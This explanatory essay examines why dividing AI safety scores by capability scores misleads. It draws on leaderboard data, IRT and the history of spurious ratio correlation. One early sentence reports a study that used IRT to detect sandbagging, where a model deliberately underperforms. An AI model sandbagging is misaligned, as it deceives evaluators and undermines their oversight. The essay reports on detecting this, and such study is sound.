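Item response theory (IRT), which exam designers developed to compare people who took different questions, is a more careful way to build a score. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A further term can allow for guessing.

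The UK AI Security Institute applied this to safety in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues), which fitted IRT models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. About ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover the full score on several individual benchmarks, which cuts the cost of testing by 97–99%. The method could also detect simple cases of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can, and cases where a company had changed the model behind its service.

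IRT therefore fixes bad safety scores for many purposes, but its scale has no true zero. The formula uses only the difference θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same. By Stevens's test, that rules out a ratio scale. Analysts usually set the average ability to zero, which gives roughly half of the models negative abilities.

Safety also has several components. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explain most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A model may do well on one and badly on another, so anyone who wants a single safety score for the numerator has to choose one factor or decide how to weight them.

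Some capability scores also use IRT. Artificial Analysis' *AI 趋势*, the Chinese edition of the company's page on AI trends, describes its new Progress Index as an IRT estimate of general capability. The research group Epoch AI has its own capability index. Its *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives that model a score of 143, against 173 for the best model. Dividing these scores makes the best model 1.2 times as capable as Haiku, while on F5's August board the best model's performance is 2.5 times Haiku's. I don't think either ratio can be right or wrong unless someone first defines zero capability.

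### Claude Haiku 4.5 and the changing index

A change of scale can alter a ratio, as F5's leaderboards show. Claude Haiku 4.5's CASI score divided by its performance score rose from 2.30 in January 2026 to 4.11 in August.

| F5 board | CASI | Performance | CASI ÷ performance | Likely index version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 95.75 | 41.7% | 2.30 | 3.0 |
| March 2026 | 96.90 | 31.1% | 3.12 | 4.0 |
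| August 2026 | 97.40 | 23.7% | 4.11 | 4.1 |

Almost all of the rise comes from the denominator. If CASI had stayed at its January value, the quotient would still have reached 4.04. F5 takes its performance scores from the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis revised twice in those seven months, so the drop of nearly half in Haiku's score doesn't reflect an equal loss of ability.

Version 4.0, released in January, dropped MMLU-Pro, a coding test and a maths competition, and added harder tests of office work, factual knowledge and physics. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below, compared with 73 on the previous version. Haiku was still at 41.7% on F5's board of 8 January, but by 3 February it was at 31.0% on F5's agentic board. Version 4.1, released on 16 June, had harder agentic tasks and dropped IFBench. Haiku was at 31.0% on F5's board of 3 June and at 23.7%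 on 6 July.

F5 doesn't give the index version, so the match to version 4.1 is based on dates, but the scores also fit. Under version 4.1, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 at 60, Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and MiniMax M3 at 44. F5's summer boards list them at 59.9, 55.7 and 44.4.

The two revisions changed the scale in different ways. From January to March, the performance scores of the five Claude models on both CASI boards fell to between 72% and 75% of their earlier values, which is close to multiplying by a constant. The revision from June to July was closer to subtracting a constant. Eight models appear on F5's boards in both months, and seven of them lost between 5.7 and 8.1 points, whether they had started at 23 or at 61. The eighth, GPT-5.5, gained 12 points, probably because F5 switched to a different setting of the model.

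Subtracting a constant from one of the scores changes the quotient by different percentages for different models. If we hold CASI at its June values, the June revision raises Opus 4.8's quotient by 10% and GPT-5.4 Nano's by 39%. The weaker model appears to have become much safer for its capability, but only because the test got harder.

Even the January revision was uneven enough to reverse a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly higher quotient than GPT-5.2 in January (1.97 against 1.93) but a lower one in March (2.60 against 2.76). The order would have reversed even if neither CASI score had changed. Sonnet was both safer and more capable than GPT-5.2 on both boards, so comparing them by dominance put Sonnet ahead both times.

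The index has kept changing since. F5 seems to use the version of Haiku that answers without extended reasoning, which LLMBase's *Claude 4.5 Haiku (Non-reasoning)* lists at 31.0. The reasoning version scored 37.1 in April, according to Dataconomy's *Claude 4.5 Haiku (Reasoning)*. It scored 30 under version 4.1.1 of the index in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* and 17 under version 4.3.2 in *Qwen3.5 9B vs Claude 4.5 Haiku*, also from Artificial Analysis, which now lists it at 7. If its CASI were 97.40 throughout, dividing CASI by the index score would have given 2.6 in April and 13.9 now.

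CalypsoAI's *Model Security Leaderboards* (2025) asked readers to note the version number when citing a metric. For a ratio, you need the version numbers of both scores.

### Counting risk instead of safety

Converting a safety score into a risk score adds no information, but it moves the zero to the other end of the scale, which is enough to reverse the conclusion drawn from the ratio.

On the August board, (100 − CASI)/performance ranks Claude Fable 5 best of the ten models, at 0.033, and GPT-5.4 Nano worst, at 0.473. CASI/performance ranks Fable last and Nano second. Greater capability lowers both ratios, which counts in a model's favor when the numerator is risk (100 − CASI) but against it when the numerator is safety (CASI).

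Comparisons of safety alone have a similar problem. Fable's CASI is 0.6% higher than Haiku's (98.01 against 97.40), but its risk is 23% lower (1.99 against 2.60). Both percentages are correct, so someone could report whichever better suits their case.

The case for a real zero is stronger for risk, since a risk score of 0 means that no attack in the test succeeded. But that zero depends on which attacks are in the test. According to F5 Labs, a new pack of 10,000 attack prompts lowered the average CASI by 12.5% in August 2025, so a model with no failures in July could easily have had some in August. The risk score also depends on CASI's weights. CalypsoAI's two hypothetical models failed against the same share of attacks but would have risk scores of 44 and 16, so "twice the risk" on this scale doesn't mean twice as many successful attacks.

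### When a quotient of two scores has a meaning

Both scores need a zero that means "none" of the thing you want to draw a conclusion about. A count of successful attacks has such a zero if the conclusion is about that test. A general capability index has no such zero, whether it averages percentages, includes Elo ratings or comes from item response theory.

The units also have to be equal along the scale, at least over the range of the models' scores. If going from 90 to 95 takes far more ability than going from 40 to 45, a score of 90 isn't twice a score of 45 in any useful sense, even if the scale has a true zero. Equal units are especially doubtful for scores near the level of random guessing or near the maximum.

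All the models' scores must come from the same versions of both tests, run with the same settings. There should also be a reason for putting safety or risk in the numerator, other than how the result looks. It helps to say the quotient aloud with the word "per" in it. "Successful attacks per hundred attempts" and "incidents per completed task" describe things a tester could count, but "CASI points per point of the Intelligence Index" does not.

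The attack success rate passes all of these checks because it is one count divided by another. If two scores lack only a true zero, and a one-point difference means the same amount anywhere on each scale, you can still calculate how much one score changes per point of change in the other. If you trust only the order of the scores, you can still check whether one model dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one.

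## Testing whether the ratio only reflects its denominator

Even when two scores can be divided, their ratio may reflect only one of them. On F5's August 2026 board, CASI and performance correlate at +0.24. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means two sets of numbers have no straight-line tendency to rise or fall together. The more capable models were therefore, if anything, slightly safer, but with ten models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about half the time.

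If you divide CASI by performance, the ratio has a correlation of −0.94 with performance. A plot would therefore show "safety per unit of capability" falling as models improve. Statisticians have known since the 1890s that dividing can create a pattern like this.

### Pearson's imp

Karl Pearson noticed the problem in data on the "personal equation", the way different observers misjudge the same quantities. Frets (1937), in *The relation of head-length and head-index of Johannsen and the spurious correlation*, quotes Pearson's 1897 paper, where Pearson admits that it took some time to see that the correlation "had nothing to do with the manner of judging". George Udny Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, describes the same problem. Two people measure the same series of objects independently, and their errors are unrelated. But the errors may be strongly correlated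 when expressed as percentages of each object's size, because both people's errors on a small object become large percentages.

Pearson imagined an imp that mixes up the bones in a collection of skeletons, so that the measurements recorded for one skeleton come from several. This removes any biological link between the measurements, but if you divide two of them by the same third measurement, the two ratios will still be correlated. Pearson called this "spurious correlation".

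The size of the effect depends on how much each quantity varies relative to its average. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, v, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For three independent quantities x, y and z, Pearson's approximate formula is

correlation of x/z with y/z ≈ v_z² / √((v_x² + v_z²)(v_y² + v_z²)).

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that in one skeleton x, y and z are above their averages by small fractions e_x, e_y and e_z. Then x/z is above its usual value by about e_x − e_z, and y/z by about e_y − e_z. These two expressions share only e_z, whose variance, v_z², is the top of the formula. Their own variances, v_x² + v_z² and v_y² + v_z², give the bottom. If all three quantities vary equally, the formula becomes v²/2v², or 0.5, so dividing two columns of random numbers by a third produces ratios with a correlation of about 0.5.

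A safety-to-capability ratio plotted against capability is a slightly different case, because the denominator appears once inside the ratio and once by itself. The same reasoning gives

correlation of x/z with z ≈ −v_z / √(v_x² + v_z²).

When x and z vary equally, this correlation is −0.71. It gets closer to −1 as the variation in x shrinks, because the ratio then depends almost entirely on z. In *Statistical properties of ratios. I. Empirical results*, Atchley, Gaskins and Anderson (1976) simulated this case among others, with at least 25,000 samples per simulation, and found that forming ratios caused large, systematic changes in the structure of the data.

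Frets re-paired numerators and denominators by hand, using head measurements from 1,149 men. Anthropologists of the time favored the head index, which is 100 times the breadth of a head divided by its length, and several had noticed that longer heads had a lower index. Among these men, the correlation between length and index was −0.43. Frets then listed the breadths in reverse order, so that each length was paired with the breadth of another man's head, and recalculated the index. The correlation was now −0.70.

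So the arithmetic alone produced a stronger pattern than the real heads did, because real heads that are long also tend to be somewhat broad. Frets and the anthropologist Franz Boas had earlier explained the falling index by "compensational growth", a supposed tendency for a head that grows in one direction to shrink in another, but Frets withdrew that explanation.

### A light man with a healthy heart

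A second line of criticism came from medicine, where doctors divide by body weight to decide whether a patient is normal. Tanner (1949), in *The Construction of Normal Standards for Cardiac Output in Man*, measured the stroke volume of 50 healthy young men, which is the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat. The average was 102 ml for an average weight of 70.3 kg, so the usual standard would be 1.45 ml per kilogram. But the line that best fitted the 50 men was

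stroke volume = 79.5 + 0.32 × weight.

A heavier man pumps only a little more blood than a lighter one, so the per-kilogram standard gives a "normal" value about 20% too high for a man of 90 kg.

The lightest man in Tanner's table weighed 48.2 kg and had a stroke volume of 85 ml. The per-kilogram standard predicts 70 ml for him, so his stroke volume is 22% above normal. The line predicts 95 ml, so it is 10% below. A doctor looking for a weak heart would get opposite answers from the two standards.

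Tanner gave many more examples in another paper that year, *Fallacy of per-weight and per-surface area standards*. In *Ratios*, Franz (2007) quotes its conclusion that many patients classed as deviant may have had "no more formidable a disease than statistical artefact".

The number that causes the trouble is 79.5, the intercept, which is where the line would cross the vertical axis at a weight of zero. If y = a + bx, then

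y/x = a/x + b.

The relation between y and x is the same straight line throughout, but y/x changes with x because of the term a/x, where a is the line's intercept. The ratio falls as x grows if a is positive and rises if a is negative. It stays constant only when a is zero. A falling ratio here reflects the positive intercept and is not evidence that y is getting worse.

### Storks and babies

The best-known version of the argument is a humorous example in Jerzy Neyman's *Mathematical Statistics and Probability*. Neyman tells of a friend who wanted to know whether storks bring babies and collected figures from 54 counties. Larger counties tend to have more of both, so the friend divided the numbers of storks and babies by the number of women. The average birth rate was 7.1 in counties with few storks per woman, 9.2 in the middle group, and 11.7 in counties with many.

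Neyman constructed the data so that the error is easy to see. The counties are in six groups of nine, and every county in a group has the same number of women. Within each group, counties with more storks have exactly as many babies on average as counties with fewer. The correlation between storks and babies is therefore zero when the number of women is held constant, but the correlation between storks per woman and babies per woman is 0.62.

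The smallest counties have 10,000 women and average 3 storks and 15 babies. The largest have six times as many women but average only 9 storks and 40 babies. Both rates are therefore high in small counties and low in large ones, so the friend's table in effect sorted counties by size.

Neyman also corrected the usual intuition that a shared denominator always creates a correlation. Under some simplifying assumptions, the two rates are correlated only if the lines for storks against women and babies against women both have non-zero intercepts. The line for babies is 10 + 5 × women (in tens of thousands), so its intercept is 10.

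A relation can pass through zero and still look like a line with a nonzero intercept over the measured range. Franz makes this point in reply to the objection that the intercept must be zero because a county without women has no babies. He gives the example of cars, whose fuel use rises steadily with distance on long trips but is disproportionately high on short ones. Comparing one car's litres per 100 km on short trips with another's on long trips would unfairly favour the second, even though neither burns fuel when parked. Likewise, you can't use the safety score of a model with no capability to work out where the line through ten frontier models would cross the axis.

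In one of Neyman's serious examples, a scholar studied whether American railway rates covered costs by dividing each railway's expenses and traffic by its length. The railways ranged from 21 miles to more than 10,000 miles long. The scholar concluded that passenger traffic barely covered its costs.

### What the August quotients contain

The line that best fits F5's ten models in August is

CASI = 92.2 + 0.048 × performance.

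The intercept accounts for 98% of the average CASI, compared with 78% of the average stroke volume in Tanner's data, so F5's leaderboard is a more extreme case. The line predicts a quotient of 5.60 for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 5.55 of that is the intercept divided by the model's performance. The actual quotient is 5.56.

The coefficients of variation support the same conclusion. They are about 3% for CASI and 40% for performance, and with those values Pearson's formula gives a correlation of nearly −1 between the ratio and performance. The actual correlation is −0.94 because the formula assumes small variations, and performance varies too much to meet that assumption.

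The clearest check is to replace the safety scores with made-up ones. In the table below, the first row uses F5's published CASI scores. The second gives every model the same CASI score. The last two reassign the published scores among the models. Risk is 100 minus CASI.

| CASI scores | CASI with performance | CASI ÷ performance, with performance | Risk ÷ performance, with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
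| As published | +0.24 | −0.944 | −0.75 |
| The same for every model | none | −0.942 | −0.94 |
| Rearranged so that more capable models are safer | +0.96 | −0.941 | −0.94 |
| Rearranged so that more capable models are less safe | −0.99 | −0.943 | +0.83 |

In the third column, the correlation between performance and the ratio of CASI to performance stays near −0.94 whether capable models are the safest on the leaderboard, the least safe, or exactly as safe as the rest. A buyer therefore can't use the ratio to distinguish the cases they would most want to tell apart.

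The quotient also ranks the ten published models in exactly the reverse order of their performance. Its correlation with CASI is weak and negative (−0.17), so models with higher safety scores tend to have slightly lower quotients.

Risk divided by performance does better, as the last column shows, because risk varies by about 50% of its average. Subtracting CASI from 100 keeps the gaps between models the same but makes the average much smaller, so the gaps are larger relative to the average. This ratio is at least sensitive to whether capable models are riskier. But Pearson's formula gives a correlation of about −0.62 for two unrelated scores that vary this much, so most of the published −0.75 would appear even if risk were unrelated to capability. The published correlation is therefore not evidence that capable models are unusually safe.

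The F5 board's Cost of Security column has the opposite imbalance. It divides price by CASI, and the implied prices range from about 1.5 to 60, while CASI hardly varies by comparison. As a result, the column ranks all ten models in exactly the order of their prices.

### A shuffling test for any leaderboard

Frets's trick with the heads works on any table that lists two scores, and a spreadsheet is enough.

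1. Divide safety by capability for each model, and calculate the correlation between the quotient and capability.
2. Shuffle the safety scores among the models and leave the capability scores where they are. In a spreadsheet, you can put random numbers beside the safety column and sort those two columns together.
3. Calculate the quotients and the correlation again, and write the correlation down.
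4. Repeat the shuffle a thousand times or so, and see where the real correlation falls among the shuffled ones.

Shuffling the scores destroys any real link between safety and capability, so whatever correlation remains comes from the division. If the correlation in the real data falls well within the range of the shuffled ones, the ratios are no evidence of a link. If it falls well outside that range, safety and capability probably are related, and plotting one against the other should show how.

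Ten models can be shuffled in about 3.6 million ways. For the August board, every shuffle gives a correlation between about −0.92 and −0.96, and the average is about −0.94, so the real value of −0.944 is typical.

The highest CASI on the board is 9.2% above the lowest, so shuffling the safety scores can reverse the order of two models only if their performance scores differ by less than 9.2%. This is true of just 4 of the 45 pairs, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and MiniMax M3. In the other 41 pairs, the same model has the higher ratio however the safety scores are shuffled.

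The quotient is easy to criticize on the August board because F5 lists only the ten models with the best CASI scores. It would reflect safety more on a full list, but moderate variation in CASI isn't enough to fix the problem. On the June board, CASI varied by 13% of its average and had a correlation of +0.49 with performance, so more capable models tended to be noticeably safer. The quotient still had a correlation of −0.84 with performance.

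### When the ratio is only one variable in a study

The same fault is harder to spot when the ratio is the outcome a researcher is trying to explain. Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, complains that people had largely ignored the warnings of Pearson, Neyman and Tanner, and works through what happens when a multiple regression includes a single ratio, either as the outcome or as a predictor.

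Among the four Claude models on the August board, the quotient falls as price rises because the more expensive models are more capable. The implied prices are 6, 12, 30 and 60, and the quotients are 4.11, 2.34, 1.68 and 1.64. Those quotients make it look as though customers who pay more get steadily less safety for the capability they buy, even though the most expensive model is the safest. The CASI scores, in the same order, are 97.40, 97.62, 94.68 and 98.01. A study that used the quotient to compare open models with closed ones, or new models with old ones, could also mistake a difference in capability for a difference in safety.

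In *The Ratio Problem*, Bartlett and Partnoy (2020) examine a well-known finding in economics that Tobin's Q, a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets, first rises and then falls as managers own more of the firm. They show that such results can reverse once the analysis includes omitted variables based on the denominator. They consider this risk pervasive across disciplines, including public health.

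### The case for correlating ratios

Many statisticians think the warnings about ratios have gone too far. Yule's *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* already pointed out that totals can mislead in the same way, because multiplying two unrelated ratios by a common quantity makes the resulting totals correlated. The choice between ratios and totals depends on which of them the causes under study act on.

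The economists Edwin Kuh and John Meyer made the strongest claim in 1955. According to *Some misconceptions about the spurious correlation problem in the ecological literature* (Prairie and Bird, 1989), Kuh and Meyer held that the question of spuriousness doesn't arise when the hypothesis is itself about ratios, and regarded the phrase "spurious correlation" as of "historical interest only".

Prairie and Bird were worried that ecologists were rejecting valid results. An animal's total metabolic rate rises with roughly the 0.75 power of its body mass, so its rate per gram falls with roughly the −0.25 power. The second relation has mass on both sides and follows from the first, but a gram of mouse still uses more energy than a gram of elephant. The error, in their view, is "spurious inference", measuring a relation between ratios and then drawing a conclusion about the numerators. Some ecologists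 had done this with lake mud. They divided both bacteria and organic matter by the dry weight of the sediment, then treated the result as a link between bacteria and organic matter alone.

Neyman would have mostly agreed with this. He thought Pearson was wrong to call such correlations spurious, because the correlation between the stork rate and the birth rate is real. The method is spurious when someone uses the rates to learn about storks and babies. The two camps mostly agree about the arithmetic but disagree about how often researchers care about the ratio itself.

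The sociologists Firebaugh and Gibbs defended ratios on other grounds in 1985. Researchers often divide by population only to remove its influence, not because the per-person figures interest them. Firebaugh and Gibbs argue that this doesn't introduce bias, and that whether a ratio is theoretically interesting is "not a reliable guide" to whether to use it. Their defence is therefore broader than Kuh and Meyer's, but it holds only if the analysis keeps every term after the division. If y = a + bx, dividing by x gives y/x = a/x + b, so the analysis has to include a/x. Their follow-up, *Using Ratio Variables to Control for Population Size*, found in simulations that the ratio method looks worse than its rival only because comparisons usually leave out one of its terms.

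*Ratio Variables in Aggregate Data Analysis* (1979) disagreed, concluding that dividing is a suitable way to control for an outside factor only under exceptional conditions. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because leaving out a/x amounts to assuming that the intercept is zero. Someone who keeps the term is estimating the intercept and slope of a line instead of interpreting quotients, and fitting a line is a reasonable way to study a tradeoff.

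### Which safety ratios can use this defence

Prairie and Bird require that the data suit correlation analysis, that the ratio repres ​​ents the concept of interest, and that the two variables don't share a large measurement error.

Incidents per completed task can meet these conditions. Suppose a company runs several AI agents and finds that those that complete more tasks have fewer incidents per task. The task count is part of both variables, but the company pays for tasks and suffers incidents, so it wants to know the rate. If each task carries a similar chance of an incident, the rate is also closer to the underlying cause, in Yule's sense. Total incidents would mislead, because the busiest agent would look the most dangerous. The third condition still needs checking, because if the company undercounts an agent's completed tasks, that agent will seem both less productive and more accident-prone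 than it is.

CASI divided by performance fails the second condition. Nobody wants CASI points per index point for their own sake, and no known process in training sets a level of jailbreak resistance for each point of benchmark performance. People use the ratio to learn whether more capable models are less safe. That question is about the numerator, so answering it from the ratio is what Prairie and Bird call spurious inference. Keeping Firebaugh and Gibbs's extra term would fix the analysis, but a leaderboard that shows one number per model can't include it.

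The hardest case is F5 Labs' own question, whether increased capability comes with disproportionate risk. That question is about a ratio, so Kuh and Meyer's reply applies in principle, and risk divided by capability would be the right quantity to examine. But risk didn't grow with capability on the August board, where the best-fitting line for risk is 7.8 − 0.048 × performance. The ratio tends to fall as capability rises, which shows only that any growth in risk was less than proportional. A graph of the two scores would have shown that risk didn't grow, without any division.

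Even the literal answer depends on both scores having true zero points. Risk is proportional to capability only if the intercept is zero, and moving either score's zero point can change the intercept.

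## Putting an error range on the ratio

The calculations so far treat the scores as exact, but a tester who drew a different set of attacks would get somewhat different scores. Dividing one score by another can magnify these errors, especially when the denominator is small.

Two more invented models, Elm and Fir, both score 60 on capability. The tester runs 200 attacks on each. Two succeed against Elm and four against Fir, so the attack success rates are 1% and 2%. Capability divided by attack success rate, which is close to Enkrypt AI's measure, is 60 for Elm and 30 for Fir, so Elm looks twice as good because two fewer attacks succeeded against it.

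The table adds 95% ranges. If the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true value. The ranges for the rates are exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, the standard choice for small counts. The ranges in the last column come from dividing the capability score, 60, by each end of those intervals. A third model, Gum, also scores 60 on capability and resists every attack.

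| Model | Successful attacks | Range for the true rate | Capability ÷ rate | Range for the quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 2 of 200 | 0.12% to 3.6% | 60 | 17 to 500 |
| Fir | 4 of 200 | 0.55% to 5.0% | 30 | 12 to 110 |
| Gum | 0 of 200 | 0% to 1.8% | does not exist | 33 upwards |

A model with a true attack success rate of 1% would withstand all 200 attacks, as Gum did, about 13% of the time. Some analysts avoid dividing by zero by adding a small number to the count, but the quotient then depends on the number they choose. Counting Gum's zero as half a successful attack gives a quotient of 240, and counting it as a tenth gives 1,200. The test supports only the claim that the quotient is at least 33.

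### Bias and skew

Suppose Fir's true rate is 2%, and the test gives 1% half of the time and 3% the other half. The test is right on average, but the quotient is 60 half of the time and 20 the other half, so it averages 40 when the true value is 30. The quotient is skewed towards high values because measuring the rate one point too low adds 30, while measuring it one point too high subtracts only 10.

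If the errors in the two scores are independent, the average ratio is too high by a factor of roughly 1 + v², where v is the denominator's standard error (the typical size of its random error) divided by its true value. Here v is 0.5, so the formula gives a bias of 25%, a little below the actual 33%. Running four times as many attacks would halve v and cut the bias to about a quarter of its current size.

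Very small denominators cause a worse problem. Franz explains that if the denominator's errors follow a normal distribution, the quotient has no true average or variance, because denominators near zero produce enormous quotients too often. In the extreme case where both scores are pure noise around zero, the average of a thousand quotients is no more informative than a single one.

A tester with several runs should therefore average each score across the runs before dividing. Franz found that most of the psychology and neuroscience studies he looked at averaged the individual ratios instead, which can make the error range much too narrow.

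### The rule for relative errors

When the denominator is well away from zero, there is a simple approximation. Write y for the numerator, x for the denominator, s_y and s_x for their standard errors, and s_xy for the covariance of those errors, which is zero if they are independent. Then

relative error of y/x ≈ √((s_y/y)² + (s_x/x)² − 2s_xy/(xy)).

Say a model has a safety score of 90 with a standard error of 1.5, and a capability score of 60 with a standard error of 3. The relative errors are 1.7% and 5%, which combine to 5.3%. The ratio is 1.5, and its 95% range, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 1.35 to 1.65. About 90% of the variance comes from the capability score, so running more attacks to measure safety more precisely would barely narrow the range.

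The rule fails for Elm. Its attack success rate has a relative error of about 70%, so the rule gives a range of −23 to 143, but the quotient cannot be negative.

### Fieller's method

The statistician Edgar Fieller published a better method in 1940. It avoids dividing until the last step.

1. Pick a candidate value r for the true quotient. If r is right, then y − rx should be zero apart from random error.
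2. Work out the standard error of y − rx, which is √(s_y² − 2r·s_xy + r²s_x²).
3. Keep r if y − rx is within t standard errors of zero. For a 95% range with plenty of data, t is 1.96.
4. Do this for every possible r. The values that survive make up the range.

Nobody has to try the candidates one by one, because squaring the condition in step 3 gives a quadratic inequality:

(x² − t²s_x²)r² − 2(xy − t²s_xy)r + (y² − t²s_y²) ≤ 0.

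If the first bracket is positive, the surviving values lie between the two roots. For the model with scores of 90 and 60, the roots are 1.36 and 1.67, very close to the range the simpler rule gives.

The first bracket is positive only when the denominator, x, is more than t standard errors from zero, meaning that it is statistically distinguishable from zero. Fir barely meets this condition, since its rate of 2% has a standard error of 0.99 points and is therefore 2.02 standard errors from zero. If we again give its capability score a standard error of 3, Fieller's range runs from 15 to about 1,000.

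Elm's rate is only 1.42 standard errors from zero, so the first bracket is negative and the error range lies outside the roots. It includes any quotient above 25 or below −158. Negative quotients make no sense here, so the range becomes "at least 25", with no upper limit. With even noisier data, the quadratic can have no roots, and the range then includes every quotient.

Franz gives a geometrical version. The model is a point on a graph with the denominator on the horizontal axis, and an ellipse around the point shows the uncertainty in both scores. The slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse are the bounds on the ratio. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, arbitrarily steep lines from the origin can pass through it.

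Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang showing that any method that always gives a finite range for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. These methods include the relative-error rule and ordinary bootstrapping, which recalculates the ratio on many random resamples of the data. Publishing a ratio only when its Fieller range is finite has the same flaw.

Fieller's method assumes normally distributed errors, which is a poor approximation with only two successes in 200. The exact interval has a finite upper limit for Elm, 500, because even one success proves that the rate isn't zero. The exact interval is better when successes are rare, while Fieller's method suits averages over many test items.

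On F5's August 2026 board, CASI divided by performance is unlikely to have an unlimited range. Even GPT-5.4 Mini, which has the lowest performance at 16.6%, would need a standard error above 8 points on that score. For performance divided by risk, a much smaller standard error could make the range unlimited. Claude Fable 5's risk is 1.99, so an error of just over 1 point would be enough.

### When logarithms help

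Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, ln(y/x) = ln y − ln x, which has more symmetrical errors. Converting the error range back gives "30, multiplied or divided by some factor", which can't go below zero.

For k successes in n attacks, the standard error of the logarithm of the rate is about √(1/k − 1/n). For Fir this is 0.495. Multiplying it by 1.96 and exponentiating gives a factor of 2.6, so the range for Fir's ratio is 11 to 79. The exact interval is 12 to 110, so the approximation nearly matches the lower end but falls well short of the upper end. If 40 of 2,000 attacks had succeeded instead, the approximation would give 22 to 41 and the exact interval would be 22 to 42.

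Logarithms work well once there are a few dozen successes. They don't work for Gum, because zero has no logarithm, or for capability scales that include negative scores.

### Comparing two ratios

Elm's and Fir's ranges overlap, but two ranges can overlap a little even when the difference between the models is convincing. It's better to put a range on the comparison itself.

To compare two models, you subtract one log ratio from the other. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Elm's ratio is twice Fir's, but the range runs from 0.37 to 11 times, so Elm could be far better than Fir or nearly three times worse. Since both models have the same capability score, the comparison reduces to 2 successful attacks on Elm against 4 on Fir. If the models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would appear more than two-thirds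 of the time. It takes about 2,300 attacks per model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 1% and 2%.

When both models face the same attacks, only those that succeed against one model but not the other help show which is safer. The analysis should pair the two models' results for each attack, because this usually gives a narrower error range than treating them as separate samples.

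### When the test changes

All these ranges account for random variation in which attacks of the same kind were sampled, but not for a change in the kind of attack. F5 adds new attacks every month and reports CASI to two decimal places with no error range. In describing its method, F5 mentions more than 10,000 new prompts a month but not how many it tests on each model.

The CASI score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B fell from 91.03 in May 2026 to 73.31 in June. If CASI were a simple percentage based on only 200 independent attacks, chance would rarely move it by more than about 7 points between two months. A fall of almost 18 points must have another cause, which could be a change in the test, the model or how F5 ran it.

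Four models appear on every CASI board from May to August, and their scores suggest that the test changed:

| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |

A harder set of attacks in June and July is a simpler explanation for the drop and recovery in scores than three companies all weakening their models in the same month and then all repairing them in the same month. GLM-5.2's scores also fit this explanation. Its CASI rose from 46.58 in July (F5 Labs, *Adversarial Tales*, 2026) to 74.65 in August (F5 Labs, 2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so its maker can't alter copies that people have already downloaded, though F5 may have changed the model's settings.

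The leaderboard notes describe the Qwen fall as the steepest decline of any model family, but F5 doesn't give a cause. The June commentary from F5 Labs (2026) introduces a new attack, Topic Bridge, and describes a chart with "a notable decline for all models in June", but doesn't connect the attack to the decline. F5 did blame new attacks for the drop in August 2025.

By contrast, GPT-5.5's CASI rose from 65.35 in June to 78.47 in July. F5 Labs called this the month's "most dramatic improvement", again without giving a cause. The other five models on both boards moved by between −1.95 and +3.55 points, so an easier test probably doesn't explain the rise. The change of setting that probably raised GPT-5.5's performance score that month could also have raised its CASI. The price implied by its Cost of Security rose from 10 to 35, so the June and July scores may be for two different products.

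Models can also change. F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff* (2026) attributes some score swings to companies updating a model without changing its name. Between February and May 2026, the original GPT-5's score moved by 29.9 points and a Gemini 3 Pro preview's by 55.7, while the scores of six Claude releases with fixed dates each moved by less than 2.5. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) therefore advises reading CASI together with the exact model version and the test date.

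A ratio can exaggerate these movements. Qwen3.5-122B's performance was 35.9% in both May and June. Its CASI divided by performance fell by a fifth, from 2.54 to 2.04, but its performance divided by risk fell by two-thirds, from 4.0 to 1.3, because the risk in the denominator tripled.

A tester can separate the causes by running the old attacks alongside the new ones and including a downloaded model whose weights and settings never change. If that model's score falls by 15 points on the new attacks and another model's falls by 17, most of the 17-point drop comes from the change in the test. Leaderboards could publish this comparison with little extra work, and it would be more useful to buyers than reporting scores to a second decimal place.

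### Ranks with error ranges

Some leaderboards already publish error margins with their scores. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives Fable 65.5% ± 6.2 on a software engineering test. The next four models score between 40.8% and 45.3%, each with a margin of a little over 6 points. If these are 95% margins, Fable's lead is real, but the order of the other four could easily be different. A University of Basel leaderboard marks models as tied when the gap between them is within sampling error.

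F5 ranks models on much smaller gaps. In August, the gap between Claude Opus 5 in fourth place and Nemotron-3 Ultra in fifth was 0.03 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the stable releases, scored 98.06, 96.45, 98.43 and 98.15 over four successive months, a standard deviation of 0.9. If two models each vary that much independently, a gap between them needs to be about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from this variation. That's a rough estimate from one model, but the top five in a more recent snapshot from F5 Labs (2026) are all within 1.6 points of each other. It would be fairer to list all five as "1st to 5th".

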